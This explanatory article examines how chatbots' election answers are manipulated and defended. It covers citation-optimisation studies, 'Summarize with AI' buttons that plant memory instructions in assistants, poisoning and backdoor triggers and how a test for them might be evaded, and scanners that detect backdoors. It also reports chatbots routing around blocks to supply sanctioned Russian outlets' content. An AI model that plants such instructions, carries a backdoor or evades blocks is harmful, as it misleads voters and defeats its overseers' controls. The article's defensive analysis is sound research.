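The firms that Israel hired sell generative engine optimisation (GEO), a service that ordinary businesses also buy. GEO means writing and placing web pages so that chatbots will cite them, much as search engine optimisation is meant to move a page up a list of links. For a broadband company, this is ordinary marketing, but a political campaign can use the same methods. Some companies have also begun to hide what they are doing.

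### What makes a chatbot cite a page?

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, gave the field its name and its most quoted number. They took the top five Google results for a question and had GPT-3.5, now long outdated, write an answer citing them. Then they rewrote one of the five pages in nine different ways and measured how its share of the answer changed. Their main measure was

$$\frac{\sum_{s \in S_c} |s|\, e^{-pos(s)/|S|}}{\sum_{s \in S} |s|}$$

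where $S$ is the set of sentences in the answer, $S_c$ the sentences that cite the page, $|s|$ the number of words in a sentence, $pos(s)$ its position and $|S|$ the number of sentences. Earlier sentences count for more. In a ten-sentence answer, the first is worth about two and a half times as much as a last sentence of the same length.

With the five pages' shares scaled to add up to 100, an unchanged page averaged 19.3. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2, a gain of 41%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2. Stuffing the page with keywords, an old search engine trick, lowered it to 17.7.

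Marketers often present the 41% as a promise of more visibility in ChatGPT. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, points out that the researchers had already given the page to the model, so the result can't show whether a chatbot would have found it by itself. Martinez found no technique that had a stable effect across platforms on whether chatbots find a page. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) found most rewriting methods largely ineffective even when the model was given the page.

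*What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) examines which pages chatbots find as well as which they cite. The researchers put commercial questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity every day for 90 days and collected 158,099 answers. Pages with a block of frequently asked questions, which consultants often tell publishers to add, got 18% more citations, but this advantage vanished when the researchers compared pages on the same website. Popular sites use these blocks more, and chatbots cite popular sites for other reasons. Summary boxes and machine-readable labels also showed no advantage when pages on the same website were compared.

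Wording passed it. Within a site, pages got about 14% more citations for each standard deviation by which their titles better matched the questions. Even so, all the page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations between pages of one site, while retrieval explained 32%. ChatGPT consulted about 26 pages per question, cited three, and never cited a page that its own search hadn't returned. In other words,

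$$P(\text{cited}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{cited} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

Suppose a chatbot retrieves a page praising Maren Holt's budget for 2% of questions about her, and cites it in a tenth of those cases. The page is then cited in 0.2% of answers. Rewriting the page so that the chatbot is 40% more likely to cite it after retrieving it raises that to 0.28%, while getting the original page retrieved for 10% of the questions instead raises it to 1%.

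These results come from small models and questions about broadband and business software, so politics may differ. For little-known software vendors, a cited third-party page that named the vendor raised the odds of ChatGPT naming it about 40-fold, compared with about fourfold for large broadband brands. If this pattern carries over to politics, an obscure candidate may gain much more from one friendly page than a president would.

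The newest test, reported in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used real web pages. The researchers published six versions of a product page for each of 80 invented brands, with identical specifications, and asked chatbots to rank them. Pages written by one method, which repeatedly revises text in response to models' rankings, came first 66% to 76% of the time with ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, compared with 17% expected by chance. Claude, which was given the same text directly, ranked those pages last on average and ranked the unoptimised page first most often. So a page tuned for some models can do badly with another. The researchers gave the other chatbots the web addresses, so this test also didn't measure whether chatbots would find the pages themselves.

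Optimisation can introduce false claims even when nobody plans to deceive. In an example from Aggarwal and colleagues, the rewriting program inserted "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" into an article about work. When Kong and colleagues checked descriptions rewritten to include statistics, their software flagged all 80 for numbers that the product specifications didn't support. In the 2023 tests, adding statistics worked best on questions about law and government, debates and opinions, which are the subjects a campaigner would care about.

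### Instructions hidden behind a button

Some companies give AI assistants direct instructions through the "Summarize with AI" buttons that now appear on many websites (Microsoft, 2026). The button opens the reader's assistant with a pre-filled request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant that keeps notes between conversations may store this as if it were the reader's own preference. It could then recommend the company when the reader asks for a recommendation weeks later.

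Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 such requests from 31 companies in links sent by email. All were real businesses, in fields such as health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Free software generates the buttons, so website owners need no technical skill to add them.

These figures count attempts. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported in its own Copilot. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, there has been too little research on how well attacks on memory work in realistic use.

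Microsoft doesn't report a political case, but it gives a hypothetical example of an instruction that makes an assistant treat one news outlet as the most reliable. A partisan site could put a button carrying that instruction under an article about Holt's budget. The button would affect only people who clicked it, and they could find the resulting entry in their assistant's settings and delete it. But the entry could influence answers on every subject the outlet covers, which a single planted page can't do.

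### The Ballot Brief

Robinson's *The Next Information War Is Already Here* quotes a *New York Times* article in which a political professional says his clients are thinking about rebuilding their websites "for machines as much as for humans". The most successful known example, however, came from a man who says he wanted to help voters.

Ben Torres Ezrick, who had held senior jobs at Google, Zoom and the video platform Rumble, found it hard to get information about candidates, so he used AI agents to compile profiles of thousands of them from the web. He published the profiles on a site called the Ballot Brief, which he hoped both people and chatbots would use. Duncan and Schaul (2026), in the *Washington Post* article *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, tested whether chatbots were using it in autumn 2026. They gave chatbots from six companies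 an address in each of the roughly 3,100 US counties and asked for a guide to every race there. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%.

These percentages cover only requests for a voter guide, which is what the site offers. They don't measure how often the site would appear in answers about abortion or inflation.

The site contained many mistakes. It credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the error. It merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one. Ezrick said he strives for accuracy, and he changed how the site works after the reporters showed him their findings. Other small sites caused similar errors. The owner of one, myvotega.com, called himself "just a guy with a laptop". *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) traced a wrong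 congressional district in a ChatGPT answer to his site.

*Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) treats the Ballot Brief as a political problem. But a founder's politics or past employer is poor evidence of slant, and the errors the *Post* describes look like careless automation. The Ballot Brief calls itself nonpartisan and says it organises its pages around offices and public sources, without endorsements. Ezrick was also open about trying to get chatbots to use his site. The site is better evidence of how much influence one person can acquire than of covert manipulation.

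The Ballot Brief may also have benefited because Ballotpedia, an established election site with about 90 staff, had been blocking ChatGPT. Ballotpedia's chief executive blamed faulty security settings. In a second round of tests, after the reporters had shown OpenAI their results, ChatGPT's rate of citing the Ballot Brief fell to 4%. Ballotpedia lifted its block at about the same time, so either event could explain the fall. In the same round, Claude began linking to the Ballot Brief frequently, after first relying on voter guides from non-profits.

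### Partisan sites dressed as local news

Covert partisanship is easier to establish for "pink slime", journalists' name for political websites that pose as independent local newspapers. Two NewsGuard analysts reported an audit of such sites in *Politico Magazine* in September 2026. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes their article at length. The analysts chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues the sites had recently covered. The chatbots cited at least one of the sites in 48.2% of 168 answers, from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Only one answer mentioned that a source was partisan.

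The missing warning is the more worrying result because it doesn't depend much on which questions were asked. The 48.2% figure does depend on the questions, and chatbots mostly cited government sources when ISD asked generic election questions for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results too, because it also sells reliability labels for news sources, as Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) notes.

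*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), an NPR report, describes a second, more covert network of 37 sites that the security firm VisionHeight linked to one another. Ten of the sites each promote one Democrat in a competitive race for the House of Representatives. The Kalamazoo Beacon, for example, claims to cover southwest Michigan but has published only 16 stories, all about the candidate Sean McCann. When NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in his district cared about affordability, ChatGPT's answer listed McCann first, credited him with the "most detailed published affordability plan" and linked to the Beacon.

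That description may be accurate, if nobody had published as much about his opponents' plans. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). Google's products rarely cited it.

NPR couldn't find out who runs the sites, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement. It is also uncertain whether the operators meant to influence chatbots. The sites' source code labels their pages as news articles, but ordinary publishers use such labels for search engines.

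### Invented polls

A falsehood can also reach chatbots through reputable sources. Wedgewood Polls appeared in June 2026 and released surveys on the midterm elections. *The New York Times* and several other poll trackers included its numbers. On 20 October, after a site that collects polls had questioned its data, Wedgewood admitted that it had made up most of the surveys.

Innovating for the Public Good (2026) had been asking seven AI and search services common voter questions about 63 races since July. For *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS*, it searched the 151,872 answers and found Wedgewood's polling figures in 869 of them, covering 15 races. None of the 869 cited Wedgewood's website, and most cited sites that list polls, such as 270toWin and RealClearPolling. Copilot repeated the figures 298 times and Gemini 13 times.

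The 869 answers are 0.6% of the total, but many of the other questions presumably had nothing to do with polls. In the Georgia races, 34 of 122 answers presented the invented poll as the latest one, and none of the answers the group reviewed included any doubt about the pollster. Because the poll was invented, like the accusation against James Talarico, this is strong evidence that it affected the chatbots' answers, but it is not evidence that Wedgewood was targeting chatbots. The firm fooled the people who compile polls, and the chatbots copied from them.

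### Activists who want models to fail

Some people plant falsehoods without wanting anyone to believe them. A Reddit group that started in January 2026 and has 46,000 followers posts nonsense for AI companies to collect. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that members of the group wrote that Donald Trump had died of rabies in June after Vice President JD Vance bit him. One post gave Vance's age as 205. For a while, people who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo got an AI summary stating that Trump had died of rabies. The summary left out the absurd details that would have shown readers the claim was a joke.

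The summary probably got the story from live search, since the supposed death was so recent. The example therefore shows that the group can mislead a search tool, but not that its posts have damaged any model during training, which is what the "poison" is meant to do.

Robbie Ford, a Monash University researcher quoted by AdNews, compares this with corporate optimisation and says it "might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign". The methods are similar, but the aims are close to opposite. Holt's supporters would want voters to trust the chatbot, so they would want a flattering claim that sounds reasonable and no publicity about how it got there. The saboteurs want people to stop trusting chatbots, so almost any falsehood will do, and news coverage of the error helps them. Reddit has left the group alone because it regards the posts as obvious satire.

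### Do small sites beat mass publication?

Measured citation rates seem to favour small operations over a huge one like the Pravda network.

| Material | Amount published | Questions asked | Answers that cited or used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Ballot Brief | Profiles of thousands of candidates | Voter guides for every US county | ChatGPT 22%, later 4%; Copilot 75% |
| Fake local news network | 37 sites; 16 stories on one of them | House races | ChatGPT, about half |
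| 12 partisan local sites | Varied widely | Topics the sites had covered | 48.2% across seven chatbots |
| Wedgewood's polls | At least 17 polls | Common questions about 63 races | 0.6% across seven services |
| Pravda network | Over 3 million articles by then | 13 questions about false claims | 8% across four chatbots |

Differences in the questions could explain most of the gap. The first three tests asked about topics the sites specialise in. The Pravda network also did much better when Alyukov and colleagues asked about claims that only pro-Kremlin sources had made.

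The small sites seem to have succeeded because their pages matched the questions more closely. Hardly anyone else writes at length about Sean McCann's plans for affordability, and few sites offered a profile of every candidate on a local ballot. Good formatting is an unlikely explanation, given what Chen and Koudas found about question blocks and machine-readable labels.

Publishing more can also help. In the NewsGuard audit, the left-leaning sites posted far more often than the right-leaning ones, and chatbots cited them three times as often. The Ballot Brief uses AI agents to write thousands of profiles. Each profile covers a different candidate and so can answer a different question, whereas another copy of a Pravda article mostly competes with the copies already online.

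Costs are harder to compare, because neither Ezrick nor the Pravda network's operators have published theirs. The Ballot Brief needed only one man and his software to compete with Ballotpedia's 90 people. The Hanover Institute's reports were probably cheap too, though it is unclear how much chatbots used them. Wedgewood probably spent the least, because it only had to make up some numbers, and sites that chatbots already relied on spread them.

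## What can be detected, filtered or undone?

A developer can keep known propaganda sites out of its training data and test a finished model for slant on any name it thinks to check. It is much harder to find a slant that nobody suspects, or to remove one. Live search is easier to fix because a developer can change which pages a chatbot reads without retraining the model, though someone has to decide which pages it should read.

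### Cleaning the training data

Developers built their quality filters to catch spam and gibberish, so well-written propaganda often passes. A blocklist instead excludes pages by their address, and TildeOpen's developers used one against the Pravda network. Blocklists are a sensible defence against an operation that publishes on its own domains, at least until the operators open new ones. They are much less effective against wording that has spread to unrelated sites, as Chinese official phrasing has.

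Removing duplicates hinders an operator who posts the same article on hundreds of sites. It is probably less effective now that a chatbot can write a hundred versions of the article, because the usual software detects repeated wording, not repeated claims.

Source records help after somebody has exposed an operation. Suppose a developer learns that 40 local news sites praising Maren Holt belonged to her party. If it recorded the address and crawl date of every document, it can find the articles and leave them out of the training data for its next model. Without records, it has to search trillions of tokens for text that reads like ordinary news. In either case, the current model has already learned from the articles.

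None of this helps much against poison that looks harmless, such as the fine-tuning data in the *Phantom Transfer* experiments of 2026.

### Testing a model for spin

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov designed a test for the kind of backdoor they had invented. The test only requires putting text into the model and reading the output, so an outsider can run it on somebody else's summariser.

The tester needs a set of ordinary articles and a list of names that an attacker might want to promote or smear. For each name, the tester runs every article through the model twice, once as written and once with the name inserted. Another program turns the two outputs into embeddings, and the tester measures the distance between them. The average distance over all the articles, $x$, shows how much that name changes what the model writes. Every name changes something, so the tester looks for one that changes far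 more than the rest:

$$\frac{x-M}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}} > 2.24$$

Here $M$ is the median of $x$ over all the names, and MAD (median absolute deviation) is how far a typical name lies from that median. The multiplier makes MAD comparable to a standard deviation. Suppose the median is 0.20 and the MAD is 0.02. A name with an average distance of 0.24 scores 1.3 and passes, while "Maren Holt", at 0.30, scores 3.4 and reveals that the model was manipulated. The tester doesn't have to know whether the attacker wanted praise, insults or support for some claim, because any of these would change the text.

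Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried this on three models spun towards different goals, all with "Twitter" as the trigger, using 40 names of large American companies as candidates. The test correctly identified the trigger and the spun models. "Facebook" also scored high, probably because it is close in meaning to "Twitter", so a tester who tries only a similar name might still get a warning.

Including the trigger on the list made the trial easier. A tester who leaves out Holt may learn nothing about her, but each added name requires running the whole set of articles again. Longer lists also produce more false alarms. If the distances follow a normal distribution, a name that isn't a trigger crosses the threshold about 1.25% of the time, so a list of 1,000 politicians would yield around 12 false alarms. There would probably be more in practice, because a notorious politician's name changes a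 summary more than an obscure one's, even without poisoning. Chatbots also vary their answers from one run to the next, so a tester would have to repeat each prompt to separate the effect of the name from chance.

An attacker could try to evade the test by training the model to write nearly the same summary with and without the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that this weakens the attack, because the trigger can't add much slant if it barely changes the summary. At the most cautious setting they tried, 40.8% of triggered summaries were positive, no more than the ordinary model's 41.2%. Other settings gave about 56%, compared with 65.3% for the main version, so an attacker who accepts a milder slant may have some room to evade the test.

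### Scanners that look inside the model

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that doesn't need a list of suspected triggers. It works because backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples unusually well. When Microsoft's researchers gave such models only the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation, the models reproduced fragments of those examples, including the trigger.

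The scanner collects these fragments, picks out promising strings and tests each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger dominates the model's attention (the mechanism that determines which earlier words most influence the next one) almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output much more predictable. The scanner does not need the exact string, because partial or garbled versions often set off the backdoor too.

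*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models (87.8%) trained to give a fixed reply to a trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models trained to write insecure code, whose output varies.

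Propaganda is more like the insecure code than the fixed reply, because a model can praise Holt's budget in many different ways. Her name may therefore not make the output much more predictable. It also appears in ordinary training data, so it doesn't stand out among the memorised fragments as a strange string would.

A later experiment gives some reason to doubt that Microsoft's method works when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor that responds to text expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Microsoft's method requires the trigger to surface by itself in the poisoned model's output, but only one of 512 short samples had anything to do with it. The experiment did not run Microsoft's whole procedure, so it is evidence against the method's premise in one case but does not show that the scanner as a whole fails.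 The paper's own scoring method picked out a text about Harry Potter that would not have set off the backdoor, though this might be enough for an investigator because it identifies the subject to ask about.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) instead looks for the trigger in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. But the trigger in its worked example, "Quartz ledger:", is again a fixed phrase that hardly anybody would type.

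Microsoft's scanner also needs the model's weights. A newspaper that downloads an open model from Hugging Face can scan it before use, but a voter or an outside auditor can't scan ChatGPT. OpenAI could scan its own models, though Microsoft tested the scanner only on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

### Removing what a scanner finds

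The scanner does not repair models. According to AI News, the main option is to discard a flagged model. That is reasonable if the model was a free download, but very expensive for a company that trained it.

Further training sometimes works against backdoors. A long run of fine-tuning on clean data almost eliminated one planted by Souly and colleagues, but Microsoft cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove a backdoor. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell whether the backdoor is gone, because the model behaves well on ordinary prompts either way.

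Knowing the exact trigger may not be enough to remove a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than those used in the poisoning could also produce harmful responses. A developer who trained the model to ignore the name "Maren Holt" might therefore leave "the finance minister" working as a trigger.

Locating a backdoor inside a model also doesn't always show how to turn it off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It broke the models' internal activity into patterns called features, some of which identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Disabling many of these features rarely stopped the switch, but features in another part of the network, which carries information from layer to layer, could suppress it.

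Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found a likely reason why removing a backdoor could damage a model. They studied models whose developers had planted harmless language-switching triggers during pretraining. For each model, they listed the ten attention heads (small components that move information between words) that mattered most for the trigger, and the ten that mattered most for choosing the output language normally. The overlap they report works out to between three and six heads out of ten, so the backdoor relied partly on components that the model needs for ordinary work.

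The signal was also hard to detect in one of those models, which has 8 billion parameters. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that tools for reading the language from the model's internal activity still indicated English through most of the later layers, although the model was about to write French. A defence that looked for early signs of French would have missed the signal.

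None of these studies planted a political opinion. If a planted preference for Holt also relies on mechanisms the model already had, perhaps those it uses to describe politicians favourably, then removing the preference could distort answers about other politicians. Retraining without the poisoned documents avoids this, but only a developer with good source records can find those documents.

### Choosing what a chatbot reads

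The Odessa Journal reports that OpenAI confirmed it was taking steps to stop ChatGPT from spreading misleading content, including material linked to state propagandists. A representative said that part of the issue came from search results and not from manipulation of the model. Even if that is right, OpenAI still has some control over the problem, because its own ranking helps determine which results ChatGPT reads.

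Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral have likewise responded to particular tests with repairs or explanations, not with a general rule for choosing political sources.

The strictest such rule is an exclusion list. In a small test by the Global Disinformation Index, a list of 191 sites kept those sites out of Claude's results but did not measurably reduce Claude's agreement with their claims. A less strict option is to buy reliability ratings for news sites and move the low-rated ones down the results. This helps when better pages exist, but not in a data void, where the low-rated pages are the only ones available.

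The chatbot then has to refuse or add a warning. Claude's answer about the village of Volnoye, which named its Russian sources and noted the lack of confirmation, is a good example. To do this reliably, the system has to count sources instead of pages. Five sites that copied one ministry statement are one source, and software that counts them as five will overstate the evidence. Refusing would avoid repeating a planted story, but it would also withhold true stories that only one small outlet has reported.

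### Who keeps the list?

Any list of bad sources gives whoever maintains it power over political information. If a few chatbots answer a large share of voters' questions and all use ratings from the same firm, that firm's opinion of a newspaper could determine whether the newspaper's reporting reaches those voters. Users would rarely notice, because answers don't show which pages were excluded. Deciding whether an outlet belongs on the list can also be a close call. Researchers classed the Latvian outlet bb.lv as state-influenced for following Kremlin narratives, and a government could use similar reasoning against a domestic outlet it disliked.

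Defenders of source ratings can reply that chatbots can label a source without blocking it. If a chatbot cites Sputnik and adds that the Russian state owns it, the reader still gets the information and can discount it. Ownership is also usually easier to verify than reliability. The assistants in the Latvian study rarely identified the hostile outlets they cited, so labelling could be used much more.

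Ownership labels would miss outlets that a state influences without owning. Somebody must also first work out who is behind a site, which took researchers months or years for the Pravda network. Still, the objection about power is much weaker against a published rule that chatbots must name a source's state owner than against a secret list of sites they never show.

### RT and Sputnik on request

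EU law bans some outlets, which removes the choice. The first measures, in March 2022, covered the English, French, German and Spanish editions of RT and Sputnik. *Defending Democracy*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, counts 32 outlets on the expanded list. DFRLab, counting differently, lists at least 17 entities and 69 individuals from Russian media under sanctions by March 2026.

On 2 September 2026, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) published a test of whether chatbots respect the EU ban on Russian outlets. Aristegui Noticias' *Chatbots de IA sortean sanciones de la UE a medios rusos* (2026) names seven chatbots that RSF asked to find content from six banned outlets, including RT, Sputnik and RIA Novosti. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) says there were six chatbots.

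ChatGPT, Claude and Grok complied most readily, producing full reviews of the international news with headlines, links and excerpts. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) quotes RSF's complaint that they did so "without consistently mentioning" the sanctions. Aristegui Noticias reports the complaint more strongly, saying that they did not mention the sanctions at all. According to Euronews, some of the summaries were produced after the chatbot had retrieved web pages stating that the outlets were under sanctions.

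Blocking Russian outlets' own addresses achieved very little with Mistral's chatbot, Vibe. It reported that it could not open RT, Sputnik or RIA Novosti but could open Vesti.ru, a site linked to the state channel Rossiya 24. It then found Sputnik's material on VKontakte, a Russian social network, and an application that retrieved RT's content from Telegram. Google's Gemini at first offered a summary but declined to give links because of the sanctions. In a later conversation it raised no objection.

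Only Meta AI refused every time, citing the sanctions. RSF takes this as proof that a chatbot can comply, according to Blick's *ChatGPT et d'autres IA ignorent les sanctions contre Moscou* (2026). The refusals support that conclusion for requests that name a banned outlet, but they don't show that Meta AI would recognise an RT article reposted on a Pravda site.

RSF tested compliance with sanctions rather than covert manipulation, so its investigation provides little evidence of how often propaganda reaches people who didn't ask for it. Someone who asks for today's RT headlines knows the source, unlike a voter who asks about the war and gets an unlabelled RT claim. Traffic figures have a similar limit. Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026) reports research that found at least 300,000 visits from chatbots to eight Kremlin-linked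 sites in the last quarter of 2025, or about 3,300 a day, but some of those visitors may have wanted RT.

OpenAI told RSF that it took the findings seriously and would look more closely at them. RSF wants the European Commission to investigate OpenAI and to start infringement proceedings over the other chatbots.

### What is in force

| Law | Whom it binds | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
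| EU sanctions on Russian media | Those who distribute the outlets' content in the EU | In force since 2022, with patchy enforcement |
| EU Digital Services Act, strictest tier | OpenAI, for ChatGPT's search function | ChatGPT designated, extra duties due by January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, training summaries | Developers of general-purpose models | In force, but the summaries name few sources |
| US Foreign Agents Registration Act | People in the US who do political work for foreign governments | In force, and producing disclosures |

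Whether the sanctions apply to chatbots depends on what counts as distribution. The ban covers online distribution, as Blick notes, and a chatbot that reproduces RT's headlines and excerpts on request comes close to that. The case for applying the ban is weaker if the chatbot paraphrases an RT article, and weaker still if it quotes RT to rebut it.

Enforcement of the EU's ban on Russian state media was poor long before RSF turned to chatbots. ISD's *Auditing the EU’s ban of Russian state media 3 years on* found more than 49,000 posts on X that linked to sanctioned domains in a single month. ISD partly blames the Commission, which had not included the banned outlets' domains in its official listings, so internet providers had to work out for themselves what to block. Slovakia's legal mandate to enforce the restrictions had expired in late 2022. In Science Feedback's *Flagged and Ignored*,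 fact-checkers reported posts carrying banned content to X, which removed one and replied that the others broke no EU law. Seven of the replies arrived within two minutes. A chatbot developer that wanted to comply would have the same trouble finding an authoritative list, and would have to add mirrors and reposts itself.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) may be more useful because it covers risks from a whole service, not individual articles. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", which brings the Act's strictest duties. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in this category, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its search function creates,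 submit to independent audits, give access to data and publish reports.

Lawyers had disagreed about whether a service that writes answers rather than returning links is a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued in February that it is. The Commission has now adopted that view, at least for ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. It is harder to count ChatGPT as a search engine when it answers from its weights alone. These duties could therefore cover a planted claim that the chatbot finds online, but perhaps not one that the model learned in training.

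The timing also weakens RSF's request that the Commission find out how far OpenAI was failing in its duty to prevent systemic risks of disinformation. OpenAI had been designated only two days earlier and had four months to comply. The more interesting test will come when OpenAI must formally assess those risks and an auditor checks its work.

The AI Act applies to the model itself. The training summaries it requires have so far not named the sites that developers crawled, so outsiders can't use them to check whether a model was trained on a propaganda network's sites. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which could include political manipulation. The Act mentions data poisoning by name in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but those rules don't normally cover ordinary chatbots.

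American law instead puts the duty to disclose on whoever is paid to publish. The Foreign Agents Registration Act let reporters read the contracts behind Clock Tower X and trace the Hanover Institute to its client. The act doesn't forbid the work or require a chatbot to pass the disclosure on to users. It is also little use against an operator like TigerWeb, which works from Crimea and doesn't need an American firm.
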